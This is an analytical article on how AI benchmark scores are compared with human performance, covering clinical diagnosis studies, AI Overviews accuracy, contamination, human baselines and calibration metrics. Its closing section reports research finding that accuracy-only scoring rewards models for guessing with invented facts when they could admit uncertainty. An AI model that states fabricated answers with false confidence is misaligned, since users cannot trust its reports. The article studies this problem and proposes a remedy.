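The failure rate and the accuracy figures come from different scoring rules. The questions ask the model to select all the options that apply, and an answer counts as a failure if it misses even one correct option or includes one wrong one. The accuracy figures include partial credit, and by that measure the models scored about 75% on differential diagnosis, according to Peter Attia.

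| | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, without partial credit | Above 80% | Below 40% |
| Accuracy, with partial credit | About 75% | About 90% |

Accuracy of 75% and failure of 80% can describe the same answers. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right on only 0.75⁶, or about 18%, of questions and fails on the other 82%.

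Final diagnosis remains easier for the models than differential diagnosis under either rule. In Rao and colleagues' statistical analysis, accuracy was about 21 points higher on final diagnosis. A patient who has just arrived at a clinic needs a differential diagnosis first, so a benchmark made up entirely of final diagnoses does not show how well a model would do at the start of an illness.

In the *Science* study, by contrast, OpenAI's o1 seemed to be good at differential diagnosis. Its lists included the right condition in 78.3% of 143 published cases, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. But a list can pass that test even if it also includes several wrong conditions, which would make it fail under Rao and colleagues' strict rule. The two studies use "differential diagnosis" to mean different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other.

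Rao and colleagues also propose a combined score meant to expose uneven performance. They plot a model's accuracy at five stages on five axes, join the points and measure the area inside. They argue that this separates the models better, since the combined scores run from 0.64 to 0.78 while overall accuracy runs only from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the extra spread comes from the geometry, because the area depends on the products of neighbouring accuracies. A model with an accuracy of 0.81 at every stage would score 0.81², or 0.66, and one with 0.90 at every stage would score 0.81. The combined score also ranks the models almost the same way as plain accuracy does. The separate results for each stage are more informative than either total.

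The study has no human comparison, so it does not show whether doctors would have matched the answer key more often than the models. Rao and colleagues switched off web search and the optional settings that let a model reason for longer, which probably lowered the scores. The cases are publicly available, which may have raised the scores. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), the Spanish general practitioner Susana Manso García adds that written cases leave out the interaction between doctor and patient.

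### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the machine-written summaries at the top of many Google search results. At the request of the New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested them with 4,326 SimpleQA questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had replaced its Gemini 2 model with Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to the Times article, which also appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The article adds that the linked websites did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second, which made correct answers harder for users to check.

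Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gives the numbers behind these percentages. The 91% comes from 1,609 overviews, because Oumi left out those whose cited passages it could not retrieve. The 37% and 56% come from only 158 questions with usable overviews in both rounds, and they are shares of all 158 overviews in each round, including the incorrect ones. Among the correct overviews alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. In the larger February sample, 842 of the 1,472 correct overviews (57%) contained at least one unsupported claim.

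As with the failure rates in the vignette study, one fault counts against the whole overview, even if the fault is an unsupported aside and the answer itself has good support. An overview contains about three claims on average, and 67% of the individual claims had support.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that Oumi had used one AI system to grade another, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for. The first objection probably explains only a small part of the 9% error rate. Webb notes that Gemini models score within about three points of their usual results on Google's own corrected selection of SimpleQA questions. (Faulty items are common in benchmarks, including τ-bench, which tests customer-service tasks.) The AI grader only had to compare responses with the official answers, which is easier than answering the questions. Oumi also checked a small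 sample of the grading by hand and found few mistakes.

The objection about real searches is harder to dismiss, and Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that it was "somewhat valid". Ordinary searches may be easier than SimpleQA, because SimpleQA keeps questions that a model failed. But it leaves out questions with changing answers, which may be harder. The New York Times article describes a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The answer in the overview was that there were no credible reports of his death, and a news story about it appeared directly below. SimpleQA's rules would have excluded such a question while the news was fresh. Accuracy on ordinary searches could therefore be higher or lower than 91%.

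Oumi nevertheless estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This assumes that every search produces an overview and is as difficult as a SimpleQA question. Many searches produce no overview, as Ortiz points out, and some people only type the name of a shop to find its website. The real number could still be very large. Google could let outsiders grade a random sample of its searches. But according to David Bader, a data scientist Ortiz interviewed, it has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that Oumi also did not test whether people would have found more correct answers in the ordinary search results.

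### Contamination

Language models are trained on large collections of web pages, and many benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers. If test items end up in the training text, the benchmark is contaminated. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out, and its score will overstate how well it does on new questions. People can also practise on old examination papers, but they read far less text than a model is trained on.

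In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They tested six models, all older than the leading models of 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B.

They first took nine questions from each subject, 513 in total, and entered the first 150 characters of each into a search engine. They classed a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search snippets and the correct answer appeared there word for word. 13.8% of the questions met both conditions. This method can miss questions that are online in different words, and it can't show that any of the models trained on the pages it finds.

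Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised scores by about four points, but they did not measure this effect. They multiplied the models' reported accuracy (74%) by the contamination rate (13.8%) and by 0.4, a factor they attribute to earlier research, so the estimate is reliable only if that factor is correct.

Their second experiment comes closer to a measurement. GPT-4o reworded 100 other MMLU questions, for example by describing a person or thing instead of naming it. The six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Llama and Qwen each lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. A model that had memorised the original wording would do worse on the new version, but so would anyone if the new version were less clear, and the researchers did not give both versions to people. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected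 from guessing among four options, so its answers may not have been recorded properly.

The paper's most dramatic figure is that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation. Reddy and Karmakar removed either a word or a wrong answer option from each question, asked the models to fill the gap, and compared the results with random guessing. That is far too low a standard, because someone who has never seen a question about the start of the First World War can still complete "the … of Archduke Franz Ferdinand". The audit makes it likely that models have seen some of MMLU, but it can't measure how much this raised their scores.

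*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing exact copies of test questions from the training text can still leave paraphrases, online discussions, fragments of solutions and text generated by other models. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers trained models on reworded benchmark questions, at about the rate at which these occur naturally. The models improved on other questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. A model can therefore gain points on questions it has never seen because it has become familiar with that kind of test, but this will not help users with other questions.

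### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is named after. If training on one mathematics test raises scores on that test but not on another, at least some of the gain is not in mathematical ability. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not whether it does well on a particular benchmark. Psychologists face the same problem when they try to measure personality with a questionnaire. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that if construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

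Researchers can check construct validity by comparing results across tests. Two tests of clinical reasoning should rank models similarly, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree more closely with each other than with a spelling test, which is called discriminant validity. If all three tests rank the models identically, the clinical reasoning tests may be measuring something much more general. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these ideas to 56 benchmarks.

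Construct validity matters less when the test tasks come directly from the job. An insurer that tests a model on 500 randomly chosen recent claims can estimate how well the model will handle future claims without knowing whether the test measures "legal reasoning". The estimate holds as long as the kinds of claims and their proportions stay similar.

### Do many tests together predict performance on new tasks?

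Not everyone can run a test like the insurer's. Defenders of benchmarks can argue that such a test is often unnecessary, because a model that does well on dozens of varied tests will probably do well on the next one.

There is good evidence for this reply. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found that a few underlying dimensions explained much of the pattern. A small selection of tests can therefore give a useful profile of a new model. Kearns developed a method that predicted models' scores on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than an existing method did. A varied set of tests also gives some protection against contamination, since familiarity with one benchmark may not improve a model's scores on the others.

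Much of this success may come from differences in model size. Large models usually beat small ones on almost everything, so in a sample that includes both, nearly any test will predict nearly any other. Kearns found that the main ability identified by earlier methods largely reflected model size, and he designed his own method to separate the two. This matters to a user choosing between several large models, because size is little help in judging which is better for a particular job. Including related models in a sample can also make prediction look easier than it is. *CogBattery* (2026), which covers 54 models and 13 cognitive tasks, therefore uses a stricter test, predicting the scores of a whole family of models from the results of other families.

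Adding more benchmarks helps only with errors that differ from one benchmark to another. If one has a faulty answer key and another is contaminated, each problem will have less effect on the average of many benchmarks. But if all 44 benchmarks supply complete information and require one clean answer, their average will still give little evidence about performance in a job where the worker has to find the information first. This is true even when results on some benchmarks predict results on a new one well, because the new benchmark usually has the same features.

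Even perfect predictions about models may not show how they compare with people. Suppose three models get 90%, 94% and 98% of routine cases right, and 50%, 55% and 60% of unusual ones. Each extra point on routine cases then goes with 1.25 extra points on unusual ones. The person in the earlier example gets 93% of routine cases right, so the same rule would predict about 54% on unusual cases, but the person actually gets 85%. The rule correctly identifies which of the three models is best on unusual cases, but only testing both that model and the person on such cases would show that the person does better.

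## Which people are compared, and under what conditions

In the last example, the person got 85% of the unusual cases right and the model got 60%. A less experienced colleague might get only 50%, which would put the model ahead. The claim that a model is "better than humans" is therefore incomplete until we know which humans took the test, what help they had and how they understood the task.

Suppose a model identifies 80 of 100 skin conditions from photographs. The scores in this table are also hypothetical, but real people might well rank in this order.

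| Who else takes the test | Score | Who needs this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A random adult | 15 | Someone choosing between a chatbot and their own guess |
| A crowdworker, who does small tasks online for pay | 25 | A company that pays crowdworkers to sort photographs |
| An average dermatologist | 70 | A patient who will see whichever dermatologist is free |
| The best dermatologist in the region | 88 | A clinic that can refer puzzling cases to her |
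| A team that discusses doubtful cases and takes tissue samples | 97 | A hospital that already works this way |

The model beats the average dermatologist but not the best one or the team, so it could be true to write in a headline either that AI had overtaken dermatologists or that it had not. Comparisons with the best specialist need particular care because the top scorer on a test was probably also lucky. If twenty equally good dermatologists take the test, one will still come first, and she will probably do worse on a second set of photographs. Choosing the best specialist by earlier results is fairer.

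A team can also be much more accurate than its members. Specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the best models at 85% to 88%. If each specialist had a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time with three specialists and 87% with seven, which is about as accurate as the best models. Real committees would gain less, because specialists often miss the same questions.

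Sometimes the alternative to using a model is having nobody to consult. A patient who cannot get an appointment for three weeks might sensibly use a model that is worse than the average doctor, as long as it identifies the conditions that cannot wait.

### Faults in human baselines

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a benchmark, under stated conditions. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used measurement theory and research on AI evaluation to develop a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines. They applied it to 115 baselines and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, list the recurring problems as small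 samples or samples chosen for convenience, different test questions for people and models, and no information about uncertainty.

A convenient sample is whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers. Even a sample of highly qualified people can be too small. In the April 2026 *Science* study, OpenAI's o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of 76 real emergency cases from Boston. The two attending doctors (fully trained hospital physicians) who took the same test scored 55% and 50%, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* Testing the same two doctors on a thousand more cases would not show whether a third would score, say, 45% or 65%.

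Comparisons also depend on how much effort people make. A crowdworker paid a fixed sum per task earns more per hour by hurrying, an incentive that models don't have. King and Worthington's comparison of peer reviews has a stronger human baseline in this respect. The human reviews came from their own service, rapidPeer, which pays reviewers well. They report that editors of major journals have called its reviews among the best they have seen. King told Times Higher Education that he had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the result.

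A low human score can also come from a bad answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, drew 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on matters such as irony, humour and moral judgement, and put them to 117 online participants, who agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average. On a benchmark about supportive language, they agreed only 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. One item on that benchmark is the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art". The official answer is "unsupportive", but participants rated the remark 69 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100 (definitely supportive).

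A model that had learned the official answers would score far higher than these participants, even though it might well be worse than they are at recognising support. The participants moved a slider instead of picking an option, so converting their ratings into answers may explain some of the disagreement, but it seems unlikely to explain a score below chance.

### A scale for the whole world population

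Romero and colleagues want to compare language models with the whole world population every time. They start with questions from existing tests, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS, and they know what share of test-takers answered each question correctly. A language model then rates how much each question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as quantitative reasoning.

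Next, a language model estimates what share of the world population would answer the question correctly under exam conditions. Its instructions include the question and the right answer, a description of the people who took the test, their success rate, and a description of the world population. It has to allow for differences in age, schooling, health and language, and for how much people forget after they leave school. If the estimated share is p, the difficulty level of the question is

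L = −log_B(p)

where B is a number that sets the size of the steps. If B is 10, one person in ten could answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred could answer one at level 2, and one in a thousand could answer one at level 3. Developers could then report how far up this scale a model gets on each ability, instead of comparing it with an unspecified "human". Romero and colleagues find that, relative to people, current models reach higher levels in knowledge than in other respects.

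The weak point is the language model's estimate. To check the method, Romero and colleagues had the model predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, and they report small errors for the best version of the instructions. But PISA tests 15-year-olds at school. A model that can predict all the pupils' results from the girls' results may still misjudge a 60-year-old farmer who left school at age ten. The final estimates can't be checked because nobody has put these questions to a random sample of the world population.

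The language model's mistakes matter most on hard questions. If it estimates that 0.1% of people could answer a question and the true share is 0.5%, it is wrong by only 0.4 percentage points, but it puts the question at level 3 instead of 2.3. Romero and colleagues measure error partly as the average difference in success rates, which such a mistake would barely change. Hard questions are also the ones on which people most often call AI superhuman. If the language model underrates ordinary people on these questions, every model on the scale will look better than it should.

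Most users need to know how a model compares with the people who would otherwise do the task, such as radiologists reading X-rays. Even a perfect scale for comparing models with the world's population would not provide that comparison, but it would help with broader questions, such as whether models have improved faster at reasoning than at recalling facts.

### Errors planted in medical papers

*Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials* (2026), a preprint on planted errors, shows how much a comparison can depend on what people think their job is. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and human reviewers found 27%. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California led the research, according to GeekWeek.

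The human figure comes from a 2008 study in which researchers planted methodological errors, such as a flaw in the random selection of participants, in three reports of clinical trials without telling the reviewers. Rust's team gave the same material to the models, none of which had special training in assessing medical papers. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% of the errors, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna found 86%, and even the weakest model found more than half. Depending on the model, a review took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes on average.

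Models might have seen the 2008 papers in their training text, so Rust's team also used 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up the originals. The best result on these trials was 99%, so memory is not a good explanation for the high scores.

The 2008 reviewers had no instruction to list every error, so their average score of 27% is compatible with a much higher ability. A reviewer who could find all ten errors planted in a paper would score 30% if she stopped at the third because three were enough to reject it. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the comparison was somewhat unfair because a language model does not stop once it has found enough errors to reject a paper. The models can also draw on today's guidelines for clinical trials, some of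 which researchers had not widely adopted in 2008.

Journals also rarely rely on one reviewer. If each reviewer found 27% of the errors independently of the others, two together would find 47% (1 − 0.73²) and three would find 61% (1 − 0.73³). The true figures are probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. An editor who uses three reviewers should still compare the model with their combined result, which would make the gap smaller than 69 points.

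Detection rates also have to be read alongside false alarm rates, since a reviewer who objected to everything would find every error. The models reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases where papers had no planted errors. Suppose a model checks 1,000 points, and 100 of them contain real errors. If it catches 96% of the errors and wrongly objects to 20% of the other points, it will flag 96 real errors and 180 points that are fine, so about two in three of its objections will be wrong. But some of the models' objections to unaltered papers, which included papers from leading medical journals, may have been justified. The most common objection was that the results did not adequately support the conclusions, and some published papers do have this fault.

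Planted errors may also be easier to find than those authors make themselves. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction, and the best model found only about 21% of them. Those models date from the first half of 2025, so the result doesn't show what current models can do, but running the same test with Claude Opus 5.5 would be a useful addition to Rust's test.

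The best models find nearly all planted methodological errors in reports of clinical trials (96% and 99%), and these figures do not depend on the human baseline. Such reports follow strict conventions, which make deviations easier to spot. The high detection rates are a good reason for an editor to run a model on these papers. Rust goes further and calls it increasingly dangerous and unethical to leave the assessment of medical research to humans alone, though he still wants people to judge how original a paper is and how it fits into its field. To find out how much better the models are than people, somebody would have to give today's reviewers the 58 recent papers and the current guidelines, and ask them to list every error.

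### The dispute over AI and doctors

In the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines and managing chronic diseases. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

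Emanuel and colleagues also change the usual comparison by setting AI alone against a physician who uses AI. They think AI alone will provide better care, because doctors who supervise a superior system will overrule it when it is right. Many doctors instead expect the best care to come from a physician who uses AI. Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on an analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, in which adding a human improved the results when the human was better than the AI and made them worse when the AI was better.

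*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes several of the studies that compare AI with physicians alone.

| System | AI result | Human result | Human side of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE | 97% favourable ratings for drawing out patients' complaints | 50% | Physicians in 159 simulated consultations |
| OpenAI's o3 | Correct diagnosis ranked first in 60% of 377 complex cases | 15.9% of 302 cases | 20 internists |
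| Microsoft's diagnostic system | Correct diagnosis about four times as often in 56 difficult cases | – | Physicians without colleagues, textbooks or internet |
| A voice assistant for insulin doses | Best dose after a median of 15 days | More than 56 days | Patients with type 2 diabetes in standard care |

In the o3 comparison, the internists and the model had different sets of cases, which is one of the faults that Romero and colleagues list. This difference cannot explain o3's higher score. Its 60% amounts to about 226 correct diagnoses. Even if o3 had been right on all 75 cases that the internists did not see, it would have been right on about 151 of the other 302, or 50%, which is still three times the internists' score.

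Working conditions probably mattered more in the tests of Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO. It was right about four times as often as physicians in the first study, but 2.3 times as often in the later *Science* study, where physicians could use textbooks and online sources. The two studies used different cases, so better access to information may not explain the whole change. Neither study tested physicians who could ask a colleague, as most can in practice.

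The 2023 insulin trial involved real patients and compared a voice assistant with the care they would otherwise have received. The assistant can talk to a patient every day, while a doctor may see the same patient every few weeks, so the assistant could get better results without having better judgement. A patient who wants the right dose soon has no reason to care why the assistant did better, but a health service should, because it might get the same improvement from a nurse who telephones more often.

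The American Medical Association, which publishes the journal, disagreed with the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies were simulations instead of blinded experiments and that others contradicted the essay's conclusion (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*). As an example, he cited a February 2026 *Nature* article that found that most patients struggled to communicate with chatbots well enough to benefit from their expertise.

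Whyte also argued that medicine involves more than these tasks. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he asked whether people with chest pain would really want to be treated by a language model in an emergency room. A framework the AMA released that month with the Digital Medicine Society lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology among physicians' lasting duties.

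The objection about simulations is strong, and Emanuel and colleagues largely concede it, acknowledging that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better, such as on cases with unusual features. Whyte's question about chest pain is less convincing, because the essay is about cognitive tasks, and Emanuel and colleagues accept that people must still perform physical procedures. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Emanuel replies to the critics that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the essay is a prediction about the next four. Rapid progress makes the prediction more plausible, but it cannot show that success in simulations carries over to patients.

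*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested clinicians who had help from AI, so it does not refute the claim about AI working alone. But it does show that scores for individual steps can improve without improving patients' outcomes, and most of the evidence from Emanuel and colleagues consists of such scores.

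Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees with more of the essay than the AMA does. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, expects AI to learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary, a skill many people thought would remain human. He thinks the essay neglects what physicians do beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments, and how much patients will continue to value that work. If he is right, a complete comparison would also need to measure both.

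Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, runs the AI clinic company Curai Health. Vinod Khosla, another co-author, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. The AMA represents the doctors whose work is at stake.

### One model, two scores

Test conditions affect models' scores too, sometimes by a lot. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), many of the models in the medical studies had no instructions or set-up suited to the clinical task, and Emanuel and colleagues think this made them look worse than they are. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

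A set-up, or harness, is the software that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. Context is the text a model has available when it writes its next word. In a long game the record of earlier moves grows, and the harness affects which parts of it stay in the context and in what form. Such conditions also affect human players, since a player who can take notes will probably do better in a long game than one who has to remember everything.

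The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare Astra with other models, because the standard set-up does not depend on who made the model. The 99.9% figure would be more useful to a company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features, provided its own tasks resemble the games. People can solve all the games, which could mean that every player solved every game or only that at least one player solved each game. Ten players who can each solve half the games may well solve all of them as a group, so a group's perfect score does not show that a typical person would get one.

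### Performance and competence

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the old distinction between performance and competence to comparisons of people with machines. Performance is how well a person or machine does on a test, and competence is the ability behind it. According to Ying and colleagues' summary of his argument, performance may not reflect competence if something about how people or machines take the test interferes. The reviewers' 27% measures performance and probably understates their competence. Astra's 62.7% and DeepSeek-R1's near-guessing score on MMLU probably understate those models' competence too.

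Someone choosing between a model and a doctor can reasonably argue that only performance matters, since a patient benefits from a correct diagnosis whether or not the doctor could have done better with more sleep. If doctors usually work without enough sleep, a comparison with well-rested doctors would mislead. But this argument requires testing both the model and the doctors under the conditions in which they will actually work. A test that denies doctors the textbooks they normally use measures neither their competence nor the performance patients can expect.

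Competence still matters when the conditions are easy to change. An editor who sees that reviewers report 27% of errors might buy a model. But if reviewers would report 70% when asked for a complete list, adding one sentence to the invitation would recover more than half of the errors they had been leaving out. The editor might still want the model, but its benefit would be smaller than the original figures suggest. Similarly, a company should not reject a model for a poor score before trying a better set-up.

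### Whether a human test means the same for a model

Some comparisons use tests that psychologists or examiners developed for people. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) object to treating a model's score on such a test as a measurement of the trait it measures in people. Psychologists choose the questions and interpret the scores based on how a particular group of people answered. The test works for another group only if it has measurement invariance, meaning that its questions measure the same thing in both groups.

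In the usual model, the score on question i depends on the trait as follows:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the person's true level of the trait, for example extraversion or reasoning ability. αᵢ is the starting level for that question, λᵢ is how much the score rises with each unit of the trait, and εᵢ is random variation. Under measurement invariance, people with the same ξ have the same chance of each score, whatever their group. If αᵢ or λᵢ differs between groups, people with the same score can have different levels of the trait.

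Many intelligence tests include repeating a series of digits, partly because people who can repeat more digits also tend to do better at other mental tasks. For people, λ is therefore greater than zero. A tape recorder would get full marks because its α is at the maximum and its λ is zero. Its score accurately reflects its ability to repeat digits but gives no information about its intelligence.

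A model can seem to have an ordinary personality on a personality test by giving the same answer to every statement. These tests often contain pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and count agreement with "quiet" as a low score for extraversion. If a model chooses 4 out of 5 for both, it gets 4 for "talkative" and 2 for "quiet", an average of 3. Human averages on one widely used test lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so the model's score looks ordinary. Sühr and colleagues point out that some models do answer this way.

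Romero and colleagues are more optimistic about putting people and models on one scale. They cite evidence that models fail more often at tasks that are harder for people, such as harder sums and anagrams, or software tasks that take people longer. This makes a common scale of difficulty more plausible, but it does not establish measurement invariance, because particular kinds of question could still be much easier or harder for a model than for people, even if the model follows the same general trend.

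Like the insurer with its sample of claims, a hospital can compare a model with its radiologists on a representative set of chest X-rays without knowing which trait the test measures. Sühr and colleagues agree that comparing scores on human tests can give valuable information about what models can do. But it is a problem if the hospital relies on the score for tasks that were not on the test. A young doctor who passes a written examination has usually also learned, over years of training, how to question a confused patient and when to call for help. Examiners can therefore take some of these skills for granted in people, but a hospital would have to test a model for each of them.

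## Calibration: whether an answerer knows when it may be wrong

A young doctor who knows when to call for help is safer than her exam marks suggest, because she hands over many of the cases she would have got wrong. Accuracy scores don't measure this ability in doctors or models.

Suppose two answerers each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. Each also flags 150 answers as doubtful, and an expert corrects any errors among those. The first answerer's flags catch 90 errors, so 10 remain among the 850 unchecked answers (1.2%). The second answerer flags at random, which catches about 15 errors and leaves about 85 (10%). The expert checks the same number of answers for both, but more than eight times as many errors remain in the second answerer's work.

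### Measuring confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

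ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

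AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

If two right answers have confidences of 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones have 80% and 60%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means confidence gives no information about which answers are right.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

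Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Confidence of 90% costs 0.01 on a right answer and 0.81 on a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected cost of stating p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term disappears only when p equals q, so exaggerating or understating one's confidence never pays. The first term is lowest when the answerer is nearly sure to be right or nearly sure to be wrong, which means that the Brier score also depends on how much the answerer knows. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.1875. A model that is always right and always states 90% scores 0.01, although its confidence is ten points too low.

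All these measures apply to the two answerers with flags. Suppose the first states 40% confidence in its flagged answers and 98.8% in the others, which matches its results (60 of 150 and 840 of 850 right). The second states 90% confidence in every answer.

| | Useful flags | Random flags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Errors left among 850 unchecked answers | 10 | about 85 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
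| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.090 |

Both answerers are perfectly calibrated, but only the first can single out its errors. A model can also be poorly calibrated and still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it states 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, it is far too confident in its errors, but a user who has noticed the pattern can check everything below 97%. This would not help with the second answerer, whose confidence is the same for every answer. Discrimination therefore matters more for dividing work between a model and a person. Calibration matters to someone who has no record of past answers and must take a stated 90% at face value.

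A model's confidence can differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between right and wrong answers and still be nearly useless for finding errors. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o answered 237 examination questions and gave each answer a confidence score. It gave a score of 8 or more to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. A teacher who checked only the five answers with lower scores would catch four errors, and the error rate among the rest would be 28.9%, compared with 30.0% for all the answers.

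### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues, traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In one example of a hallucination, an open model got Kalai's birthday wrong three times in a row.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays do not. If the training text mentions somebody's birthday once or never, the model can do little better than spread its probability over many dates. That spread may be well calibrated, but when the model outputs a single date, such as "15 June", the user sees none of the uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model's error rate on such arbitrary facts after this stage should be at least about the share of them that occur only once in the training text. If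 20% of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always earns nothing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, and they suspect that "I don't know" would score lower there than a passable answer containing invented facts.

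Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the instructions. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If an answerer has a chance c of being right, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only if c is greater than t. The penalty for an error is one point when t = 0.5, three when t = 0.75 (the paper gives two, apparently by mistake), and nine when t = 0.9. When t = 0.9, an answerer who is 80% sure loses one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), and one who is 95% sure gains half a point.

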